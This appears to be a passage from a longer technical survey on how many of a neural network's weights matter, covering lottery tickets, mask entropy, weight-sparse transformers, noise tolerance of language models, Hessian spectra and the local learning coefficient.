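Pruning with retraining starts from weights that a dense network has already learned. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin asked whether the small network left after pruning could have learned the task by itself from the start. Sparse networks usually train badly. When Frankle and Carbin trained randomly chosen subnetworks of several image classifiers, the sparser ones learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. The subnetworks they found by pruning a trained network did much better.

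### The original experiment

The record of which weights to keep is called a mask, a list m with a 1 for each kept weight and a 0 for each deleted one. Frankle and Carbin's procedure has four steps:

1. Give the network random initial weights θ₀ and train it.
2. Delete a fraction of the weights, usually 20%, choosing those that are closest to zero after training.
3. Reset the surviving weights to their values in θ₀ and train them again, with the deleted weights fixed at zero.
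4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network is as sparse as desired.

A subnetwork is a "winning ticket" if it matches or exceeds the full network's test accuracy without needing more training steps. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a dense network with random initial weights contains a winning ticket much smaller than itself.

The smallest network tested had 266,000 weights and classified handwritten digits. It learned fastest with 21% of its weights left, reaching its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. With 13.5% left, its accuracy at the point of lowest validation loss was 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's, and with 3.6% left the two accuracies were equal. The effects were larger in small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR10, whose tickets learned up to 3.5 times as fast as the full networks and were up to 3.5 percentage points more accurate.

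To test whether the starting values matter, Frankle and Carbin kept the ticket's connections but gave the surviving weights new random values. The digit classifier's accuracy then fell below the full network's when 21% of the weights remained, whereas the original tickets matched the full network down to about 3%. The ticket therefore depends on its starting values as well as its connections. Its weights moved further during training than the other weights did, so the starting values don't work because they are already close to the final ones.

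### Larger networks and rewinding

The experiment did not carry over directly to larger networks. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues repeated it on standard image classifiers at high sparsity in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). In four of the five networks below, the subnetworks lost two to three points of accuracy and were about as accurate with new random values as with their original ones.

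Rewinding solved this problem by resetting the surviving weights to their values from an early training step instead of their initial values. The last column shows how much training the full network needed before its subnetworks became stable (defined below). The subnetworks began to match the full network's accuracy at about the same point.

| Network and data | Full network, accuracy (%) | Subnetwork, original initial values | Subnetwork, new random values | Training needed before the rewinding point |
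|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | None |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR10 | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 0.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR10 | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 78.1 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 3.5% |

To test whether a subnetwork was stable, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of it from the same starting values but with the training images in a different order. They then measured the error of weighted averages of the two trained copies. If the error stays flat from one copy to the other, both have reached the same low region of the loss, and the order of the images made no important difference. At the highest sparsities, subnetworks matched the full network only when they passed this test. ResNet-20 and VGG-16 subnetworks were stable from initialisation when the learning rate was lower or rose gradually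 at the start of training. These subnetworks also matched the full networks, although some of the full networks trained this way were less accurate.

The choice of weights matters only beyond a certain sparsity. In VGG-16, which has 14.7 million weights, randomly chosen subnetworks matched the full network when more than 16.8% of the weights remained. Between 16.8% and 1.2%, only subnetworks found by repeated magnitude pruning matched it, and below 1.2% none did. In ResNet-20, which has 274,000 weights, the two limits were 80% and 13.4%. So a random fifth of VGG-16's weights is enough to train it on this task, but ResNet-20 needs most of its weights unless they are chosen by pruning a trained network.

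### Where the hypothesis stands

The original claim has held up for small image classifiers, and it holds for larger ones after rewinding or with a suitable training method. In *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, Maene, Li and Moens (2021) rewound large networks to initialisation with a training method that passes the stability test. But they found evidence that retrained tickets end up in the same regions of weight space as the dense solution. They conclude that magnitude pruning could not have found these tickets without first training the dense network.

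This undermines the main practical hope, which was to pick out the small network in advance and never train the large one. Popular methods for pruning at initialisation barely beat random pruning, according to the literature reviewed in *No Free Prune* (Kumar, Luo and Sellke, 2024). *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists efficiency and scalability as open problems.

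Iterative pruning is particularly hard to scale to language models. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, reaching 10% density takes 11 rounds, since 0.8¹¹ is about 0.09, and each round is a complete training run. Much of the recent work on language models therefore addresses other questions, such as how many weights of an already trained model have to change when it learns something new. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) further trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on mathematics and a sorting task, letting a random 1% of the weights change and freezing the rest. The results matched or exceeded those of training all the weights. Nearly all of 20 different random selections of weights worked, though any two had only about 0.5% of their combined weights in common. Performance held up with as few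 as roughly 0.05% of the weights trainable and collapsed at around 0.01% or below.

The frozen 99% kept their pretrained values, so they may still contribute to the model's answers. The experiment shows that the change needed for these tasks is small and can be made through almost any sufficiently large set of weights. Adewuyi and colleagues explain that if only a few directions in weight space affect the model's answers, and each involves nearly all the weights, a random subset of weights can produce approximately the same movement. They estimate about 44 such directions for the smaller model on the sorting task. However, runs with random masks collapsed more often than runs that trained every weight.

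### What a winning ticket proves

A winning ticket with 5% of the weights shows that a network that small can learn the task to the same test accuracy as the dense network, given the right connections and starting values. This result is about the task and the architecture, and it doesn't mean that the other 95% of the weights are idle in the trained dense network.

As with any pruning followed by retraining, the surviving weights can take over work that the deleted ones did in the dense network. In the repeated procedure, only the first round ranks weights by their final values in the dense network. Later rounds, which make most of the deletions, rank them by their values in a network that has already been pruned and retrained.

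Test accuracy is also too loose a measure of whether weights do nothing, because a ticket that is more accurate than the full network must give different answers on some images. Pruning the finished network in one shot tests this more directly.

Frankle and Carbin conjectured that training a dense network amounts to finding and training a well-initialised subnetwork, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks. If this were true, much of a trained dense network might be left over from subnetworks that training didn't select. They presented the idea as untested, and the existence of tickets doesn't establish it, because the dense network may use all its weights even though a small part of it could have learned the task alone.

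### Subnetworks with untrained weights

A mask can improve a network's accuracy even if no weight is ever trained. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) describes masks, called "supermasks", that gave an untrained network 86% accuracy on handwritten digits and 41% on CIFAR10, where guessing scores 10%. The paper also reports that an ordinary ticket can still work with new starting values if each weight keeps its original sign.

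Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, went much further with a method that trains only the mask. Each weight w from neuron u to neuron v keeps its random value and gets a score s. The network uses the weights with the highest scores in each layer and treats the others as zero. After each batch of images the method updates every score by

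s ← s − α · (∂L/∂I_v) · Z_u · w,

where α is the learning rate, I_v is the input sum of neuron v, and Z_u is the output of neuron u. The score rises if the weight's contribution, Z_u·w, pushes neuron v in the direction that lowers the loss L. Weights that are currently switched off also receive updates, so they can come back.

On ImageNet, a subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 matched the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34 while using fewer weights. Training selected which weights to keep but did not change their random values.

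Later proofs use sums of random numbers to explain why such subnetworks exist. Suppose we want to approximate one weight of a trained network by adding up some of n random numbers between −1 and 1. The numbers have 2ⁿ subsets, each with its own sum, so n needs to be only a modest multiple of log₂(1/ε) for some subset's sum to come within ε of the weight. For an error of 0.001, log₂(1/ε) is about 10. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) used this idea to show that the random network needs to be larger than its target only by a logarithmic factor, whereas earlier proofs required a polynomial factor.

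*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to attention layers. Deleting entries from two random matrices can make their product approximate an arbitrary matrix, which is generally impossible with only one random matrix. An attention head uses its query and key matrices only through their product, and likewise its value and output matrices, so the argument applies to both pairs. The proof also covers whole transformers, but only those without normalisation layers, which practically all language models have.

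These theorems do not guarantee that the subnetwork is sparse. *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Natale, Ferré and colleagues, 2024) points out that the subnetworks in nearly all earlier proofs keep a constant fraction of the random network's weights, and so have more nonzero weights than the network they approximate. A sparser subnetwork requires a larger random network, because there are fewer masks to choose from. The size needed depends on how much information a mask can carry.

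### The information in a mask

A network with N weights has "N choose N/10" different masks that keep exactly a tenth of them. The base-2 logarithm of this number is the number of bits needed to specify one of the masks. For large N it is close to N·H₂(0.1), where H₂ is the binary entropy,

H₂(d) = −d·log₂ d − (1 − d)·log₂(1 − d).

With d = 0.1, this is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.47. A free choice of mask at 10% density can therefore carry up to 0.47 bits per original weight, or 4.7 bits per kept weight. For a network with a million weights, that is 469,000 bits.

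| Density | Mask bits per original weight | Mask bits per kept weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 4.7 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 8.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 11.4 |

Counting nonzero weights leaves out the information in the mask, which records which weights were kept. Suppose a network keeps 10% of its weights and stores each one in 4 bits. The values then take 0.4 bits per original weight, and the mask can take another 0.47. The total of 0.87 bits is 22% of what the dense network needs at 4 bits per weight, even though only 10% of the weights remain. Untrained subnetworks are the extreme case, because a short random seed can regenerate all their values and only the mask has to be stored. Natale and colleagues mention a practical use in distributed training, where computers that share a fixed random network can send each other masks instead of weights.

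Their theorem about sparse subnetworks uses the same entropy. To approximate a target to within an error ε by summing exactly k of n random numbers, n·H₂(k/n) must be at least about log₂(k/ε), so the choice of numbers must provide about as many bits as the target's precision requires. Keeping 10% of the random weights therefore requires roughly twice as many of them per target weight as keeping 50%, and keeping 1% requires roughly 12 times as many.

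The figure of 0.47 bits is an upper limit, and a mask may contain much less information about the task. Adewuyi and colleagues chose their random masks without looking at any data, so those masks contain none. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose an effective parameter count equal to the number of nonzero weights plus the mutual information between the mask and the training data. Mutual information measures how many bits one learns about the mask by knowing the data. In the exact version of their theorem, they multiply the number of nonzero weights by a factor for the precision of each weight, so both terms are in bits.

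By this count, two networks of equal sparsity can differ in size. A mask chosen at initialisation without using the data adds nothing to the count, while one found by repeated training and pruning may add nearly its full entropy. Kumar and colleagues argue for this but do not measure it in realistic networks, where mutual information is too hard to compute. They instead measured how much noise, such as random labels, small networks could memorise. With the same number of nonzero weights, networks pruned by the lottery ticket procedure memorised more than networks pruned at initialisation. This supports the proposal, but better starting values could also contribute to the difference.

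Their theorem applies to networks that fit their training data closely enough to memorise some of its noise. Under the theorem, such a network's output can vary smoothly between examples only if its effective parameter count is large enough. Kumar and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't cover recent large language models, which typically see each training text only once. The bit count for masks doesn't depend on the theorem and applies to any network.

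### Sparsity in other bases

Setting individual weights to zero is one way to make a parameter vector sparse. Another is to write the vector of N weights as a sum of N perpendicular directions, each multiplied by a coefficient, and set some of the coefficients to zero. Alabdulmohsin, Markeeva and colleagues (2021) conjecture in *A Generalized Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that winning tickets exist for every such choice of directions. Their procedure is the same as before, except that it deletes the smallest coefficients.

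The first experiment used randomly chosen directions in the weight space of a convolutional network with 28,950 parameters. Deleting the coefficient of one direction changes every weight a little, and the pruned network generally has no weights at zero. The procedure still found sparse solutions about as accurate as the full network on CIFAR10. At least in this network, a small trainable part can consist of a subset of directions rather than a subset of weights, and counting zero weights would not have detected it.

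Some directions are better than others. In a fully connected network, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues removed whole inputs from the first layer and kept the full network's accuracy of about 52% with only 150 (5%) of the 3,072 colour values in each image. When they described the images by wave patterns, as JPEG compression does, they needed only about 2% of the inputs. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so a few broad waves capture most of what this rather weak classifier used. The wave version also amounts to low-rank factorisation of the layer. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call their results preliminary, and they tested only small networks. Like ordinary tickets, their solutions come from retraining, so they show which restricted sets of weights are enough for learning, not which directions a finished network leaves unused.

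### Language models trained with almost all weights at zero

Researchers can also force a network to be sparse throughout most of its training, rather than look for a sparse network inside a dense one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small language models trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They gradually lowered the number of nonzero weights allowed over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

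Gao and colleagues made the models sparse so that they would be easier to understand. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task, where a circuit is a set of neurons and channels with the nonzero weights between them. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation. At equal loss, circuits in the sparse models had about 16 times fewer connections than circuits in dense models of similar overall quality. The circuit for closing strings has 9 connections, and its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit that tells nested lists from flat ones is much less isolated. It uses 4 connections in a simplified diagram, but its channels have 283 connections in total.

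Sparsity makes the models worse for their size. When Gao and colleagues allowed fewer nonzero weights in a model of fixed width, its loss on ordinary code rose while its circuits shrank. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights improved both the loss and the circuit size. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors process scattered weights inefficiently. Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits simple.

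Training made the sparse models spread their computations over very large matrices, where each computation can have its own connections. A dense model of the same ability has far smaller matrices and seems to use the same weights for many computations, which would explain its larger circuits. The fraction of zero weights therefore depends on how large a model's matrices are, even if what it has learned stays much the same, so the sparse models don't show that 99.9% of an ordinary model's weights do nothing. The positions of the nonzero weights also hold information. At a density of one in 1,000, a free choice of positions can carry 11.4 bits per nonzero weight, nearly as much as a 16-bit value. Gao and colleagues note that widening a model with a fixed number of nonzero weights allows more possible positions for them.

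Even in these models, some of the remaining weights appear to do nothing. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed nonzero weights one at a time from two sparse and two dense models. In all four, the effects on cross-entropy ranged from more than 10⁻³ to less than 10⁻⁶, and effects below 10⁻⁶ are too small to distinguish from measurement noise. Some of the weights with no apparent effect in the OpenAI model may come from its training method, which keeps at least four nonzero weights in every neuron. Gao and colleagues suspect that this rule preserves some useless neurons. A weight can also appear to do nothing when removed alone because other weights duplicate its function.

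Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. A rule passed if keeping the weight only where the rule applied preserved most of the weight's effect, and keeping it only elsewhere preserved little. Rules passed for 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights sampled in the two sparse models, but for only 1.5% and 0.4% in the dense ones. Among the sparse models' weights with the largest effects, rules passed for about a quarter. Most of the nonzero weights sampled in the sparse models, including most of those with the largest effects, therefore had no rule that passed.

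## Perturbation and curvature: how many directions matter

Pruning misses free directions that combine many weights, which show up only when all of those weights change together. The simplest experiment that changes weights together adds a small random number to every weight and measures how much worse the network performs.

### Random noise and the worst direction

Let δ be the list of changes to the weights, each drawn independently with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the weights start at a minimum of the loss, these changes raise the loss by about ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian. This is half the sum of Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ over all i and j. On average, δᵢδⱼ is σ² when i = j and zero otherwise, so only the diagonal entries of H contribute to the expected rise. The expected rise is therefore about ½σ² tr H, where the trace, tr H, is the sum of the diagonal entries and also the sum of the eigenvalues.

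The most harmful change δ of a given length points along the eigenvector of the Hessian H with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, and raises the loss by ½λ_max‖δ‖². Random noise with standard deviation σ in each of d weights has length about σ√d, so a random step of length 1 has σ² = 1/d and raises the loss by tr(H)/(2d) on average.

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, and its Hessian has ten eigenvalues of 1 and 990 of 0. The trace is 10, so a random unit step raises the loss by 10/2,000 = 0.005 on average. The worst unit step raises it by 0.5, a hundred times as much, because only about 1% of a random step's squared length lies in the ten sensitive directions. Trying more random steps hardly helps to find the worst one, since fewer than one in a million would raise the loss by more than 0.025.

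The average rise doesn't show how many directions matter either. A network with 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.01 has the same trace, and its loss also rises by 0.005 on average, but all its directions matter equally. The average rise under random noise measures total curvature, and the same total can come from ten directions or a thousand.

Noise tolerance also depends on how the weights are scaled, so two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how much noise they tolerate. For example, the ReLU rescaling described earlier can make a neuron's output ten times larger without changing the network's function. The same noise in the neuron's outgoing weights then has ten times the effect on the next layer and raises a quadratic loss 100 times as much.

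### How much noise language models tolerate

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to chat models with seven or eight billion weights and tested their general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. Qwen2.5-7B's scores for mathematics and general knowledge stayed at 0.84 and 0.76 up to a noise level of σ = 0.0015. Its programming score was 0.88 without noise, 0.86 at σ = 0.002, 0.74 at 0.004 and zero at 0.006. Chen and colleagues call the region where scores barely change a basin. The smallest model in the same family, with half a billion weights, hardly had a basin, and the 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's.

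The flat bottom of the basin depends on how answers are scored. These benchmarks mark each answer as right or wrong, so a model can become less confident without losing a point. When Chen and colleagues measured likelihood instead, performance changed smoothly with the noise, without a plateau. Even inside the basin, the models often worded their answers differently. Comparing output probabilities would therefore show that this noise changes the model's behaviour.

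In a model with seven billion weights, noise of 0.001 per weight adds up to a step of length 84. Chen and colleagues also used gradient steps to search for the most harmful direction, matching the length to that of random noise. Even the smallest step they tested in that direction destroyed all the abilities they measured. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, moves the weights in directions that are neither random nor the worst possible. Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful requests moved Qwen2.5-7B in a direction along which its safety score collapsed quickly, while its other scores held up. A model's tolerance of random noise does not reliably predict how a deliberate change will affect it.

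Studies disagree on whether longer training makes a model more tolerant of noise. Chen and colleagues found that the basin widens during pretraining. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that noise of a fixed size raises perplexity more in models trained on more text. Beyond a certain point, further pretraining makes the noisy model worse, although the intact model keeps improving. The choice of measure could explain the conflict, since a benchmark score can stay the same while the model's probabilities change. The perplexity result is more relevant to how much of a network is idle, and it is consistent with Wang and Tu's finding that translation models trained on more data had fewer dispensable components.

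An average that stays flat can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added noise of σ = 0.001 to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Many noisy copies did better than the original on one task and worse on others. With larger models, a larger share of copies improved on a given task, and a copy's rank on one task was less predictive of its rank on another. At the same noise level, Chen and colleagues saw no change in the mathematics score of Qwen2.5-7B.

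Part of the difference may come from how answers were marked. Gan and Isola used a strict checker that rejects a correct number in the wrong format. When they took a vote among the 50 best of 3,000 noisy copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, the vote corrected the answer itself on 12.3% of the problems and only the format on another 19.0%. The corrected answers are still hard to reconcile with the idea that such noise changes nothing.

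Noise that barely affects the loss can also change what a model later learns. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), researchers changed the weights of a partly trained model by a relative size of 10⁻⁵, then trained it for 200 more steps. Its validation loss ended close to that of an unperturbed run, but the two models disagreed on the most likely next token in 35.7% of cases. The researchers had picked an especially sensitive moment in training, and most of the difference arose in the steps after the change.

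### Few large eigenvalues, many small ones

Counting the directions the loss depends on requires the individual eigenvalues of the Hessian, not just their sum. For a model with 168 million weights, the Hessian has about 3 × 10¹⁶ entries, too many to store. But multiplying it by a vector takes only about as much computation as calculating two gradients. The Lanczos algorithm starts from a random vector and repeats this multiplication. After m steps, it gives m representative eigenvalues and estimates how many of the true ones each represents.

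Most such studies find a few large eigenvalues and a great many close to zero, known as the bulk. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) describes the bulk as numerically indistinguishable from zero, because the estimates have limited precision. An eigenvalue in the bulk may therefore still be positive.

Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, looked much further into the bulk of the curvature spectrum, using a language model with 168 million weights trained on 3 billion tokens. They ran 1,200 Lanczos steps and stored every intermediate vector, which took about 750 gigabytes. This let them resolve eigenvalues up to about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest.

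In language models trained with small or medium batches of text, researchers found about as many large eigenvalues as there were tokens in the vocabulary (8,192). The corresponding directions lie mostly in the last matrix, which turns activations into a score for each token. Earlier studies of image classifiers had found about as many large eigenvalues as there were classes. The two results are similar, since a language model in effect classifies each context, with one class for each possible next token.

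Below this group, the eigenvalues shrink gradually. The i-th largest is roughly proportional to i^−α, with α about 0.65 for the Hessian and 0.96 for the Gauss–Newton matrix. The Gauss–Newton matrix is the part of the Hessian that remains if the network's outputs are treated as linear in the weights, and it has no negative eigenvalues. The directions in this tail involve all layer types, roughly in proportion to how many weights each type has.

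This curve has no natural cutoff below which directions stop mattering, so a count of the directions that matter mostly reflects the chosen threshold. With an exponent of 0.96, a threshold ten times lower includes 11 times as many directions, and with 0.65 it includes 35 times as many. The small eigenvalues also add up. If the exponent is 1, the directions ranked from one million to ten million contribute as much to the trace as those ranked from 100,000 to one million.

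Small eigenvalues matter more when the weights move far, as they do when someone deletes many of them. Suppose the 990 flat directions of the earlier example had eigenvalues of 0.001 instead of zero. A random unit step would raise the loss by an average of 0.0055, only slightly more than the earlier 0.005. But a step of length 30 within those directions would raise it by ½ × 0.001 × 30² = 0.45, almost as much as the worst unit step.

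The loss can change along a direction whose Hessian eigenvalue is exactly zero, because the Hessian captures only second-order effects. For example, the loss w⁴ has zero curvature at w = 0 but rises to 1 at w = 1.

The Hessian of the training loss can also have negative eigenvalues, which mark directions in which the loss would fall. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) reports very large ones in OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model on Wikipedia text. The analysis used only ten Lanczos steps, too few to resolve the bulk of the spectrum. Negative eigenvalues complicate noise tests because they cancel positive ones in the trace. A model whose Hessian has eigenvalues of 1 and −1 would show no average change in loss under noise, although its outputs depend on both directions.

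### How far the quadratic picture holds

All these calculations rely on the quadratic approximation. To test it, Meterez and colleagues replaced the loss at a checkpoint with a quadratic built from the Gauss–Newton matrix, continued training on that, and evaluated the resulting weights in the real model. From a checkpoint at 80% of training, the quadratic version predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for another 5–7% of the training run. From a checkpoint at 10% of training, it failed almost at once. The approximation is therefore good for training steps near the end of the run, but the test didn't cover the much larger changes that pruning makes.

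Curvature also connects the layers. Granziol and Juarev split Qwen-0.6B into its 28 layers and multiplied a random vector by the full Hessian, then by a version without the entries that link different layers. The two results had an average cosine similarity of 0.31, where 1 would mean the same direction. If every layer interacted as strongly with each of the others as with itself, the figure would be about 0.19. A layer's own curvature is therefore stronger than its link to any other single layer, but weaker than its 27 links combined. A method that examines one layer at a time would miss free directions in which changes to several layers compensate for each other.

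### Counting the directions that carry behaviour

Matveev and colleagues propose a count that says how many directions are needed to rebuild a trained network's performance. Their behavioural loss is half the squared output distance introduced earlier, averaged over a probe set P of inputs, with f_θ for the altered network and f_θ* for the trained one:

L(θ) = (1 / 2|P|) Σ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖².

The Hessian of this loss has a simple form. Let J be the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each output number on the probe set and one column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that weight. Differentiating the loss twice gives JᵀJ/|P|, plus a term multiplied by the difference between the two networks' outputs. At the trained weights this difference is zero, so

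H = JᵀJ / |P|.

For a direction v of length 1, vᵀHv = ‖Jv‖²/|P|. To leading order, this is the squared change in the outputs, averaged over the probe inputs, divided by the squared distance moved along v. It can't be negative, so directions can't cancel each other as they can in the ordinary loss.

Matveev and colleagues then rank the eigenvectors by eigenvalue and rebuild the network from the first k. Starting from a reference point θ_ref, they keep only the part of the displacement θ* − θ_ref that lies in those k directions. The behavioural recovery rank is the smallest k at which the rebuilt network reaches a chosen level of performance, which can be a fixed error or accuracy, or a given share of the improvement from the reference point to the trained network.

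In the two-weight network y = (w₁ + w₂)x, with trained weights (3, −1), the only direction with a non-zero eigenvalue is (1, 1). Projecting the weights onto this direction, with zero as the reference point, gives (1, 1). The output is still 2x, so the recovery rank is 1 out of 2, even though setting either weight to zero on its own would change the output.

The main experiment used tasks of known difficulty. A randomly chosen "teacher" network with ten inputs, ten hidden neurons and ten outputs produced the data, and "student" networks with 3 to 20 hidden neurons learned to reproduce its outputs. Each student neuron has 21 parameters. With zero as the reference point, the recovery rank grew by 10.8 directions for each neuron added up to the teacher's width, and by 1.7 for each neuron beyond that. About 19 of the 21 directions added by each extra neuron are therefore unnecessary at the tolerances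 used. When Matveev and colleagues estimated the width at which growth slowed from the data, instead of fixing it at ten neurons, they got 9.5, with a 90% confidence interval of 8.6 to 11.3.

The rank also settled early. For students at least as wide as the teacher, the number of directions needed to reach a fixed error grew by at most 25 between step 1,025 and the end of training at step 4,000, while the test error fell by a factor of between 10 and 1,000.

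The flattening disappears at strict tolerances. When the rebuilt network had to recover 98% of the improvement, the rank kept growing with width and approached the number of eigenvectors that Matveev and colleagues had retained. They attribute this to many directions of small but non-zero curvature, whose number grows with width. As with the large language model, the count for this small network depends on how many weak effects one is willing to ignore.

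Matveev and colleagues also trained classifiers of handwritten digits with 26,506 to 152,970 parameters. In these networks the rank kept growing with width, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but stayed a small fraction of that number. They computed 12,000 directions for each network, which is less than 8% of all directions for the widest one. These were enough to reach 92% accuracy, about what a linear classifier achieves on this task. The widest network's full accuracy was 96.9%, so the version rebuilt from these directions could make more than twice as many errors.

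The digit classifiers were rebuilt from their initial weights rather than from zero, so they kept their random starting values in all the remaining directions. The result shows that a small part of what training changed is enough for 92% accuracy, but it doesn't show that the starting values in the other directions could be deleted. Zhang and colleagues found, by resetting single layers, that a network can come to depend on starting values that training barely changed.

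### Why pruning keeps more

Matveev and colleagues compared the recovery rank with the number of parameters kept by three one-shot pruning methods, which removed the smallest weights, whole neurons, or the weights with the lowest Optimal Brain Damage scores. In the digit classifiers, all three methods had to keep more parameters than the rank. In the student networks, the number they kept continued to grow after the student reached the teacher's width. Matveev and colleagues also ordered directions by their estimated contribution to the behavioural loss, which also depends on how far the weights had moved along each direction. This roughly halved the rank, so that all three methods kept more parameters than the rank at every width.

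Most of the redundancy in these networks therefore involves combinations of weights. But part of the gap comes from leaving the surviving weights unadjusted, as the earlier refitting result shows. The comparison also favours the recovery rank, because each direction counts as one item no matter how many numbers it contains.

The recovery rank also depends on the probe set and the reference point, although in the student networks the flattening persisted when Matveev and colleagues varied both. Rescaling the weights of ReLU neurons changes the eigenvectors without changing the function, so two networks that compute the same function can have different recovery ranks. The Hessian describes the network only near its trained weights, but a network rebuilt from a few directions can lie far from them. In one set of students, the quadratic estimate was too high when k was small, roughly right near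 the recovery rank, and too low for large k in wide students. The networks were also tiny by current standards, and each digit classifier was trained only once.

### The volume of nearly equivalent weights

Another measure of degeneracy is how much of weight space behaves almost like the trained network. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance that random starting weights would fall in such a region around a trained network. The region contains the weights for which the KL divergence from the trained network stays below a threshold. Ordinary volume wouldn't work because a completely free direction, such as the weight on a pixel that is always black, makes it infinite.

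For Pythia-31M, a language model with 31 million weights, and a threshold of 0.01, they estimate the chance at one in 10^360,000,000. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits training software usually uses to store a weight. Two things besides precision raise this figure: trained weights far outside the usual range of starting values are improbable at any precision, and the method tends to underestimate the volume.

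Underestimation is hard to avoid because random directions explore such a region poorly. In the example with ten curved and 990 free directions, almost every random direction has about 1% of its squared length in the curved ones. At a tolerance of 0.005, a typical random line leaves the region after about one unit, so the region looks like a ball of radius 1, although it extends without limit in 990 directions. In n dimensions, the volume depends on the average of the nth power of the radius, so nearly all of it comes from a few very long directions that random sampling almost never finds.

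Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling flatter directions more often, using the curvature information that the Adam optimiser already collects. They found that the volume shrinks as a language model trains, so more training leaves fewer nearby weight settings that behave the same. This is consistent with the growing sensitivity to noise reported in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*.

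### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient describes how quickly this volume shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it at a minimum of the loss, using V(ε), the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For very small ε,

V(ε) ≈ C·ε^κ,

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. C is a constant, and the exponent κ, usually written λ, is the local learning coefficient. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^κ, so specifying a point in the smaller region takes κ more bits.

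If all d eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive, the region is an ellipsoid. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ, the loss reaches ε at a distance of √(2ε/λᵢ). The volume is proportional to the product of these d distances, so it shrinks as ε^(d/2), and the coefficient is half the number of parameters. The sizes of the eigenvalues affect only the constant C.

Free directions lower the coefficient because the region doesn't shrink along them as ε gets smaller. If only k directions are curved and the others are completely free, the coefficient is k/2. The two-weight network has a coefficient of ½ instead of 1, and the network with ten curved directions has 5 instead of 500.

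Directions in which the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic also lower the coefficient. For a loss of w⁴, the width of the region within tolerance ε is proportional to ε^¼, so that direction adds ¼ instead of ½. Lau and colleagues give the example of the loss w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero only where one of the weights is zero. The region within tolerance is mainly a strip around the line w₂ = 0, with a width proportional to ε^¼, so the coefficient is ¼. Counting eigenvalues would suggest that neither direction matters, because every entry of the Hessian at the origin is zero. Half the number of non-zero eigenvalues is therefore only a lower bound on the coefficient.

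*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats a low coefficient as a sign of low complexity and high degeneracy. This is strictly true only as the tolerance approaches zero. The table compares three networks with 1,000 weights each.

| Eigenvalues | Average cost of a random unit step | Cost of the worst unit step | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
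| Ten of 1, the rest completely free | 0.005 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Ten of 1, the rest 10⁻⁹ | 0.005 | 0.5 | 500 |
| All 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 500 |

At a tolerance of 0.005, the weights of the network in the second row can move more than 3,000 units along any of its 990 nearly flat directions. For practical purposes, this network behaves like the one in the first row, but its exact coefficient is a hundred times as large.

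Researchers estimate the coefficient by moving the weights randomly around their trained values. Lau and colleagues' procedure adds noise at every step, while the gradient pulls the weights towards low loss and a spring-like force of strength γ pulls them towards their starting point. The estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss, where n is the number of training examples and β = 1/log n.

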